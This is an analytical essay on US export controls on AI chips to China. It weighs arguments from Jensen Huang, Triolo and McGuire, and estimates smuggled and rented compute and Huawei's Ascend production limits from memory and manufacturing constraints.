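Patel spent much of the April interview putting the case for controls to Huang. He asked why chips would tie China to American technology when Teslas and iPhones had not. Huang answered that a driver can change car brands in a day, whereas processor designs such as x86 and Arm keep their users because so many programs depend on them. Huang has a point about software, but it shows only that leaving CUDA is slow and expensive, and a government willing to pay can still make its companies leave.

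Patel then asked how Nvidia could beat Huawei on quality if China would do just as well without Nvidia. Huang said that Chinese customers take Huawei's chips when they have no better choice. This resolves the contradiction, but it also means that access to better chips would give China more computing power, which worries supporters of strict controls. Huang accepted this and said that the benefits to American technology were worth it.

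The most serious reply is that America's lead in computing power gives it time to prepare for dangerous models. Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, appeared in America first, partly because American laboratories have more computing power. Patel pointed out that Anthropic could therefore hold it back while American companies repaired their programs. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, it would hardly have mattered whose chips it used. Huang replied that China already had enough computing power to build one. If he is right, selling China more chips does less harm. But he also claimed in May that China had all the chips it needed, and so did not need Nvidia's, which makes the sales look less valuable.

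Huang's account of what is at stake also shifts. He has said at different times that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese, that half come from China, and that half of AI developers are in China. Only the last claim would measure what Nvidia loses by leaving the Chinese market because, as he has pointed out himself, many Chinese researchers work for American companies.

The risk that Huawei will win customers abroad depends on how good its chips become. Chinese factories are stuck at what the industry calls 7 nanometres, several generations behind the processes Nvidia can use. Patel doubted that tuning a model for Huawei's chips could make up for that. Huang said manufacturing matters less than people think. By his account, Nvidia's Blackwell chips are 50 times better than its Hopper chips, although the transistors improved by only about 75%, and the rest of the gain came from design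 and software. This makes it more plausible that Huawei could catch up without the best factories, but it also suggests that Nvidia, which has better designers and software, could keep its customers outside China for some time.

### How scarcity helps Chinese suppliers

In *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), Triolo argues that Chinese chipmakers used to avoid Chinese equipment because it was worse and they had to compete with the world's best factories. Chinese toolmakers therefore had little chance to test their machines on leading production lines and fix the faults. The October 2022 controls took away the foreign alternative, and he calls them "rocket fuel" for Chinese toolmakers. He expects that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without government support, which he says was inconceivable in 2022.

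The memory maker CXMT, for example, lost access to American equipment in January 2025 and has since become what Triolo calls a key incubator for domestic toolmakers. He expects these toolmakers to apply what they learn at CXMT to processors, which are harder to make.

The Chinese government then backed its chip industry with money and political support. The third phase of the national chip fund has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), and a newer venture fund for advanced technology may mobilise up to a trillion yuan ($144 billion) and wait 15 to 20 years for returns. Huawei, with strong support from the top of the government, leads a network of about 2,000 companies, and its founder wants China to be roughly 70% self-sufficient by 2028.

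David Feith objects that China's drive for self-reliance in chips predates the controls. This has some force, since a fund in its third phase was clearly not created in response to the 2022 controls. Triolo rejects the view that China would have done the same anyway, but he can accept that the subsidies are older than the controls, because he argues that the change was in the factories' willingness to buy from domestic suppliers. That seems plausible, although much of his evidence comes from unnamed people in a secretive industry.

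Dutch and Japanese equipment makers make a related argument about repairs. According to Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), they believe that if they withdraw their service engineers from China, Chinese engineers trained on the machines will quickly replace them, and the companies will no longer see what Chinese factories are doing. These companies have an obvious interest in staying. The paper, *Silent Saboteurs*, also describes how China benefits when they stay. With foreign engineers still servicing the machines, the manufacturer SMIC reportedly raised the share of usable chips on Huawei's Ascend line from 20% to 40% in about a year. The choice is therefore between speeding up China's replacement of foreign engineers and speeding up its chip production.

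Engineers may also learn to do more with less when chips are scarce. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged about 4% of OpenAI's price for a model of similar ability, after redesigning its models to make the most of limited hardware. Huang cites such work as proof that a shortage of computing power leads researchers to cleverer methods. Goujon and colleagues accept that the achievement was real but think efficiency adds to computing power rather than replacing it. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips. Economists have separately used company data to study whether restricted companies innovate more.

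Chris McGuire gave the most direct answer to the self-reliance argument in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), a podcast debate with his CFR colleague Sebastian Mallaby. He estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as good as Huawei's and, based on Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times as good in two years. China's chip industry could therefore grow faster because of the controls and still fall further behind. Triolo himself describes problems caused by China's haste, including corruption scandals at the national fund and resentment of Huawei for poaching other companies' engineers. He thinks full freedom from American technology is "still quite distant".

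How much this matters depends on how long the contest lasts. The head of a large AI laboratory once told Mallaby that the controls only had to slow China for three or four years, because by then AI would be improving itself and the race would be over. If that is right, a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s is a small drawback. Mallaby now doubts it, because companies need years to build AI into their work, however good the models are. If the contest lasts decades, facing a rival with its own complete chip industry is a serious disadvantage.

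### Links that no rule forbids

According to the openness argument, strict controls lead people to avoid more than the law prohibits. A university may turn down a legal joint project because its Chinese partner could be on the Entity List next year. Manufacturers have similar reasons for caution. Goujon and colleagues describe a December 2024 provision under which the United States can claim authority over chipmaking tools made anywhere in the world if they contain a single American chip. A foreign toolmaker with Chinese customers then has a reason to cut ties with either its American chip supplier or those customers.

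China has also grown more suspicious. Its semiconductor association advised members in 2024 to be careful when talking to foreigners about the industry, and the commerce ministry has since blacklisted the research firm TechInsights for its reporting on Huawei's chips, according to Triolo. As a result, outsiders know less about Chinese progress, and American officials have to set export limits with worse information. Eitel fears that decoupling could go much further, and that allies could rebel against American rules while Beijing retaliates using its control of minerals and older chips, until the world's technology industry breaks apart and everyone is worse off.

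Mallaby is more worried about losing China's help with the dangers of AI. He argues that in 2022 the United States could have treated China as a partner in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states, but that it could hardly expect such help after choosing to deny China chips. On a recent visit, he found Chinese academics and lab heads debating how to make AI models do what people intend, which suggested to him that talks with China about these dangers were possible.

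McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, said officials had considered this and rejected it. They thought Beijing saw arms control as a trick that had helped America win the Cold War, and they judged joint management with China much riskier than a large American lead. He added that rivals can still cooperate on narrow safety problems, as Washington and Moscow quietly did on devices to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Neither man can show how Beijing would have responded if Washington had made the offer.

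Supporters of controls can also point out that DeepSeek released a leading model, with details of its training, more than two years after the first chip rule, so the controls evidently did not stop that kind of openness. Exchange can also harm American interests. McGuire notes that Chinese laboratories train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, which lets them catch up with less computing power. Still, a published model does not replace people working together, and the damage to joint work is hard to measure because there is little record of projects that were never started.

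### Dependence or exchange

People who want more trade in chips can want it for opposite reasons. Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes an excellent model that runs equally well on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Someone who values exchange should be delighted, because researchers everywhere can use it. The model is less clearly good for Nvidia, because customers who can run the best models on any chip have less reason to stay with CUDA. Huang supports open models and told Patel that splitting the world into two ecosystems would be "extremely foolish", but the single ecosystem he has in mind is American.

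Selling chips to China to create dependence may even add to the suspicion that critics of strict controls want to reduce. American officials had explained this strategy in public, and within a week of the H200 announcement, Sacks said that Beijing had worked it out and was rejecting the chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

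Nvidia's argument also fits poorly with Triolo's. His evidence is mostly about chipmaking equipment, and selling H200s to China would not restore Chinese factories' access to American tools. The popular compromise of selling China chips but not equipment would leave most of the pressure he describes in place. He also believes that China will not turn back. If he is right, new sales come too late to restore the old dependence. Huang's argument depends on there still being time, and he told Patel that it was "not too late".

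### Controls that fail and controls that cost too much

Critics often argue both that the controls don't work and that they do great damage. Mallaby separates these complaints. The evidence that the controls don't work is that Chinese companies smuggle or rent chips, and that their models are, by his estimate, only three to six months behind. The complaint about damage applies even if the controls hold China back, because the United States may lose more in revenue, influence and cooperation than it gains.

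A government can respond to failing export controls by enforcing them better, as BIS tried to do with its November rule on remote access, but better enforcement worsens any harm the controls cause. McGuire accepts that evidence of the controls hurting the United States would be worth discussing, though he disputes most of what critics have offered.

The complaint that the controls leak also partly conflicts with the complaint that they help build a Chinese chip industry. If Chinese companies can easily get American chips despite the controls, there is little scarcity to push them towards Huawei's. Both complaints could still be true, because fear of a future cut-off may be enough to make companies invest in Chinese suppliers, and chipmaking machines, which are large and need regular servicing, are much harder to smuggle than chips. The controls could then be leaky enough to let China train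 good models and strict enough to create a Chinese equipment industry. That would be the worst result for the United States, and it is possible, but critics have to show that both effects are happening.

### The questions in dispute

The cases for strict and permissive controls part on these questions of fact:

- How much computing power do the controls keep from China, after smuggling and rental?
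- How soon can China make enough good AI chips of its own, and how much sooner because of the controls?
- Would Beijing let Chinese companies depend on American chips if Washington sold them freely?
- Do restricted Chinese companies produce better technology than they otherwise would, or do they mostly spend more to replace what they could have bought?
- How far does a shortage of chips hold back Chinese AI models and their military use?
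- How much do companies in the United States and other countries lose in sales, and does the loss reduce their research?
- Has research between the two countries declined because of the chip controls, or because of wider hostility between their governments?

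## How much computing power the controls keep from China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%. Supporters of strict controls can cite the 5% figure, but it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which together may provide more computing power than the chips it counts.

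### Two ways to count China's share

Epoch AI based the 5% figure on the revenue that Nvidia, AMD and other chip companies reported. It filled the gaps with analysts' estimates and press reports, then divided the chips among their owners. China's share consists mostly of Huawei's Ascend chips and weakened American ones such as the H20. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that the researchers ran the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation) and reported the middle result. Because H100e measures theoretical speed, a Huawei chip that reaches half its theoretical speed in practice is still counted at the full figure.

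A newer estimate, from October 2026, is based on customs records and domestic production, and covers the chips that have ended up in each country since 2022, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself.

The two figures are compatible. The customs estimate runs to a later date and probably includes some smuggled chips, since Chinese customs officers have no reason to omit servers that American law barred from sale to China. The ownership estimate also includes only Huawei among Chinese chipmakers. By ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba, Cambricon and other Chinese companies had made chips totaling another 200,000 H100e.

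### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The estimate draws on evidence of chips that went missing outside China and chips on sale inside it.

To estimate the number of missing chips, they began with the cases from 2024 and 2025 that they found in indictments and press investigations, which totaled about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. They reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undiscovered cases. The increase affects the result far more than the reduction. Their central guess, based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of the smuggling has been discovered, which means multiplying the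 known chips by about four. The multiplier would be 10 if only 10% had been discovered and 1.25 if 80% had. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

The estimate for chips on sale multiplies the number of dealers in China by each dealer's yearly sales. It assumes that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips. The median estimate for the two years is the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips.

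Epoch AI then averaged the two results, which makes the final range look firmer than it is. Its lower end of 290,000 is higher than that of either method (180,000 and 230,000), because two separate simulations rarely produce very low numbers together. If both methods rely too heavily on the same news reports, averaging does not correct the error. Other estimates give only limited support, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from the CNAS model. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e, and CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumed that more of the chips were Blackwells.

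Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of Epoch AI's list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, Nvidia could not find some 50,000 chips (111,000 H100e) that Megaspeed had bought. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Without Megaspeed's chips, the list falls to about 171,000 H100e. But Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, also cites a report in The Information that a single intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be half the chips Epoch AI thinks were smuggled by the end of 2025, though the report relies on two people's accounts and some of the chips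 may have been Megaspeed's.

Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on anyone getting caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. This supports the view that smuggling was large, but the 180,000 can't be added to the 660,000, since many of the same chips may be in both. Countries' trade records also often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

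SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain, thinks the total is larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres, it would be about 1.1 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 1.7 million if all were B200s. Both totals are in or just above the upper part of Epoch AI's range, though SemiAnalysis may also be counting chips that arrived in 2026.

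### Adding the figures up

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a share of just over 5% is about 1.1 million. The world total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them, so counting them as China's raises its share without changing the total. The table makes this adjustment using Epoch AI's low, median and high estimates, then adds chips from the other Chinese chipmakers and a cautious figure for rented chips.

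| Chips counted as China's | Low smuggling (290,000 H100e) | Median (660,000) | High (1.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 7.0% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Plus other Chinese makers (200,000) | 7.9% | 9.7% | 14.4% |
| Plus chips rented abroad (670,000) | 11.2% | 13.0% | 17.7% |

If smuggling is at the median estimate, chips inside China make up 9.7% of the world's total, very close to the customs estimate of about 10%. The match is partly luck because the estimates are for different dates, but it suggests that the 5% and 10% figures describe the same situation. At that level of smuggling, smuggled chips would provide about a third of the computing power in China, compared with 18% at the low end of the estimates and 55% at the high end.

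ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from Chinese factories and just over a million rented abroad. The author's colleague separately estimated how much computing power China's models would need for training and use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Only about 1.8 million of that is in China, so licensed sales of 890,000 H200s would increase the stock inside the country by about half.

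### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, remote access was generally legal if neither the chip's owner nor the owner's parent company was Chinese, because BIS did not treat such access as an export. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it logically inconsistent to restrict a chip's sale but not its remote use. This criticism is persuasive if the aim is to limit China's computing power.

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, so estimates range widely. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. To get the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracted chips sold to China or to companies that do not rent them out, which left 16 million. King then subtracted what the leading American AI laboratories use, which left 11 million,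 and sorted through the remaining unidentified buyers, which reduced the total to 9 million. Chinese companies would reach that limit only if they rented every available chip that those laboratories did not. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000, the amount that press reports support.

ChinaTalk's median estimate is 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up known and reported projects, then allowed for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Some of the reported projects were still under construction in early 2026, so the last row of the table may slightly overstate what China was renting at the end of 2025.

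The delay in sending data between countries does not seem to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it does. During training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so it makes little difference whether the engineers are in Johor or Beijing. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. Rented chips are likely to be newer than those Chinese companies can buy, and the cloud company keeps them running, whereas Nvidia does not service smuggled chips.

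In principle, the November rule covers most of the rented computing power, because staying below its limit of about 760 H100e per site would mean spreading 670,000 H100e over almost 900 unconnected data centres. If Chinese companies lost all the rented computing power, the total available to them would fall by about a quarter on the median estimate of smuggling.

Chinese companies probably won't lose all the computing power they rent abroad. ByteDance's main business is choosing which videos to show people, so it is well placed to use the exemption for recommender systems. Existing operators that miss the February deadline for a licence risk restrictions on future exports, but this is a weak threat to a company that needs no more chips. BIS has suggested that some earlier rentals broke existing rules, although Morrison Foerster describe its claims about them as "contestable". The Carnegie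 Endowment warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to use data centres in the United States, and Nanos and colleagues note that these companies may even build their own there.

The early commercial effects have been large. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. A week before the rule came out, Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business.

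The rule may slow growth in the computing power China rents more than it reduces what China already rents. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cited a South China Morning Post forecast that rented computing power would rise from about a million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Most of that increase would need new data centres, whose owners must now get licences before the chips arrive.

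### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

Grunewald forecast that, excluding rentals, legally imported H200s would provide about 60% of the computing power China added in 2026 and Huawei's chips 25%, with the rest coming from smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad. His total was equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. If each B300 counts as 2.3 H100e, the same as a B200, that is about 740,000 H100e, including some 440,000 H200s.

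Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. Nvidia's sales figures suggest around 90,000, but some of the chips sold may still have been outside the mainland, for example in Hong Kong. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e, nearly five times Grunewald's figure. If smuggling and illegal foreign production matched his forecast, H200s supplied 4% to 8% of the new computing power instead of 60%.

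Smuggling may also have been much larger than he expected. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of apparent AI servers in the public trade statistics for 2026. They identified the servers by their price: those reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median for all smuggling before 2026. Newer chips and higher prices make this conversion rough, and the customs category also includes unrestricted servers.

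Grunewald's forecast was therefore badly wrong about where China's added computing power would come from, but perhaps not about the total. With his figure for smuggling, China would gain a little over a million H100e in 2026, more than his central estimate but within his 90% range of about 350,000 to 1.4 million. With the SemiAnalysis figure, it would gain about 1.5 million. In either case, China seems to have added more computing power in a year with few licensed H200s than Grunewald expected it to add with many. This makes the H200 licences look less important than both sides assumed, although Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is an estimate and Huawei's chips may perform worse than their specifications.

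### Whether the controls explain the gap

Estimating how much computing power the controls keep from China requires a guess about what it would have bought without them. If China's share of all AI chips had matched the 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue that it once provided, it would have owned 4 to 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. On the median estimate of smuggling, it had the use of about 2.6 million, including rented chips, which is 34–47% less. The shortfall would be 44–55% with low smuggling and 11–29% with high smuggling. Its size therefore depends mostly on the amount of smuggling, which nobody can measure well.

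Even that calculation attributes the whole shortfall to the controls, but Chinese companies might not have kept up with the enormous rise in American spending even without them. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. That month Amazon said it expected to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone, mostly on AI. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less money and less reason to buy chips on the American scale.

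Other countries' shares are another reason for caution in attributing China's low share to export controls. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%, everyone else has 18%, including Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states, most of which face much lighter controls or none. Some of the chips in South-East Asia also serve Chinese customers. Low spending can produce a low share even without export controls.

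Chinese spending on the H20 helps to separate the two explanations. Chinese customers bought nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban of April 2025, which gave them only about 220,000 H100e. At $27,000 each, the same money would have bought about 670,000 H200s. The controls therefore deprived China of around 450,000 H100e on these purchases alone, roughly a fifth to a third of the shortfall on the median estimate. This somewhat overstates the loss, because the H20 is strong at running models. Making up the rest of the shortfall would have cost Chinese companies another $26–53 billion at the same price, a large sum but one they might have been able to afford.

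Prices also suggest that Chinese buyers wanted more chips than they could get. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Downing reported in November that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. Companies that had chosen to spend less would not pay this much. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the House Select Committee on China that computing power is the binding constraint and "it is not cash". The prices partly support his claim, but they show only that some buyers were short of the best chips, not that China as a whole would have matched American spending. The controls may be partly responsible for the low spending, since a cloud company cannot spend its budget on chips that nobody will sell it, or earn revenue from services that it lacks the chips to run.

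Even without export controls, the worldwide chip shortage of 2026 would have limited China's purchases. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls the shortage a binding constraint on building data centres. Chinese companies would have had to outbid American ones, so they might have got less than their old share, and at higher prices. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a country must buy more computing power every year just to keep its share. China's share of the chips owned worldwide has fallen even though its stock has grown.

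The controls probably keep a good deal of computing power from China, since buyers there pay a lot to get around them. But the shortage of H200s in 2026 is poor evidence for this, because Beijing blocked most of the ones Washington had licensed.

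## Whether China can make enough AI chips of its own

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, but its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that production could hardly meet Chinese demand and that the company could not expand abroad for now, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Jensen Huang's fear that Huawei would win Nvidia's foreign customers therefore looks premature. But if Chinese factories can catch up within a few years, controls on finished chips will soon matter little.

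A chip company's output of computing power is a simple product:

computing power produced = number of chips × performance per chip

In a September 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI forecast that the company would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 0.6 H100s per chip. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 3.9 per chip. Nvidia's 26-fold lead in total computing power therefore comes from making about four times as many chips, each with nearly seven times the performance. The estimates are uncertain, but even at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei, its chips provide only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

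### What holds back each chip

Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, to make its processors. A processor's speed depends heavily on how many transistors (tiny switches) the factory can fit on it. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. TSMC prints circuit patterns with advanced lithography machines that export controls keep out of China. SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030. Until then, it expects SMIC to stay at what the industry calls 5–7 nanometres while TSMC moves on to 1.6 and 1.4.

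The next difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. Defects fall on a silicon wafer more or less at random, so a large die (a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer) is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. Huawei seems to have designed the Ascend 950, its main new chip of 2026, to reduce this problem. The 950's two dies are about 400 mm² each, compared with about 665 mm² each in the older Ascend 910C. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. SMIC's real figures are secret, and designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest, so these percentages are only illustrative.

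The smaller dies also make the 950 weaker than the 910C it replaces, at about 0.5 H100e against 0.76. In December 2025, McGuire noticed this decline in performance in Huawei's published plans. He suggested that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC might have made most or all of the earlier chips, which Huawei obtained illegally. A teardown found TSMC processors in the 910C. The 950 is therefore a better guide than the 910C to what China can make without foreign help.

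Software reduces performance further. DeepSeek had great trouble with CANN, Huawei's alternative to CUDA. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. McGuire also cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, rather than the 76% its specifications suggest. If every Ascend chip lost that much, Huawei's 880,000 H100e would amount to about 700,000 in practice.

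Software is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. The work needs no restricted machines, and Chinese laboratories that are short of chips have good reason to report bugs and help fix them. Unlike earlier Ascend chips, the 950 can run code organised the way CUDA programs are, which should make it easier to move programs to it. One sign of progress is the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

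### Memory limits the number of chips

HBM is the tightest limit on how many chips Huawei can make. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before the American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. To estimate this year's production, it matched each Ascend model to the memory that fits it. The last column below converts the number of chips using the ratings above.

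| Model | Chips in 2026 | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, which smuggling in 2025 helped to preserve | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

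About 40% of the year's computing power therefore depends on foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that Huawei cannot legally refill. To work around the shortage, Huawei uses slower memory in the 950PR. Slow memory does little harm while a model processes the user's question, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but it holds the model back when it generates the answer. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is used to generate answers and train models.

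The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Making 240,000 of the 950DTs would take nearly a million working stacks, at four per chip. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier. If Huawei made none of these chips, its total for 2026 would fall by only about 14%. Forecasts for later years would fall much more, because they assume that Chinese HBM production grows from this base.

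The market also suggests a shortage. Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei has also raised the price of the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much. A Chinese company that cannot buy a B300 at the normal price may still buy the 950DT.

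### Two forecasts

McGuire made his forecast nine months before Epoch AI did. His median case was in line with the highest public estimates of the time, and his high case was twice that level.

| | McGuire, median case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Huawei H100e, 2026 | 630,000 | 1.3 million | 880,000 |
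| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's output, 2026 | under 3% | about 4% | under 4% |

(The H100e figures for McGuire apply Epoch AI's chip ratings to his mix of models.)

McGuire's median case for Huawei's output was too low. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 matches the figure he had described as twice the highest public estimate. Many forecasters seem to have underestimated Huawei's stockpile of foreign silicon and memory. The error hardly affects his conclusion, because even double the output would be only a few per cent of Nvidia's.

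The two forecasts differ more about the years after 2026. McGuire forecast that Huawei's production would double again in 2027, to two million chips in his median case, or about a million H100e. Epoch AI calculated that with Chinese HBM alone Huawei would not reach a million H100e until 2028, when that would be about 1% of Nvidia's output. A million H100e is barely more than Huawei makes now. Even after two years of very fast growth, Chinese HBM would do little more than replace the stockpile and the slower memory that Huawei is using in 2026.

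The 1% figure is a pessimistic baseline, since it leaves out chips like the 950PR and any smuggled HBM. Including the 950PR, Huawei's chips with Chinese memory already come to about 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's plans that it will keep using slower memory, but adds that the plans could change if the shortage is bad enough. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would make only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

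Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would therefore have nearly 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11-fold and its advantage per gigabyte to grow to ninefold, for a total gap of about 100-fold. HBM would still limit how many chips Huawei could make, but the weaker performance of each chip would matter almost as much. The forecast depends on CXMT raising the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

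McGuire expected no Huawei chip to beat the H200 before the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, but Huawei has since sped up its plans. The training version, the 960DT, should now be ready in the first quarter of 2027, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*. Its memory bandwidth would be 9.6 terabytes a second, twice that of the H200. But ServerNews (2026), in *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*, also gives its memory capacity as 288 gigabytes. That is three times as much as in the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI assumes for 2026, so a given supply of HBM would equip a third as many chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) took the faster schedule into account, including a planned sevenfold rise in performance over two generations, and still expected Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030.

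### Stacking processors after 2030

Huawei plans to work around SMIC's limits in the long term by stacking one layer of processor on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of 5-nanometre-class circuits could hold about as many transistors per square millimetre of chip as a single layer made with a far more advanced process. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, although such a chip would use more power and cost more to make.

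Phone processors get LogicFolding first because they are small and run cool. According to Epoch AI, if 70% of phone dies work, about half of randomly paired stacks will have two good dies. At the same defect rate, only one or two in a hundred stacks of 800 mm² dies will. Testing the dies before joining them can avoid much of this waste, but a chip that draws hundreds of watts is still hard to cool. The first Ascend processor with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack 1.6-nanometre-class layers in its Feynman chips in 2028, which would give them nearly four times the density of that year's Ascend chips.

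### Making up for weak chips with more of them

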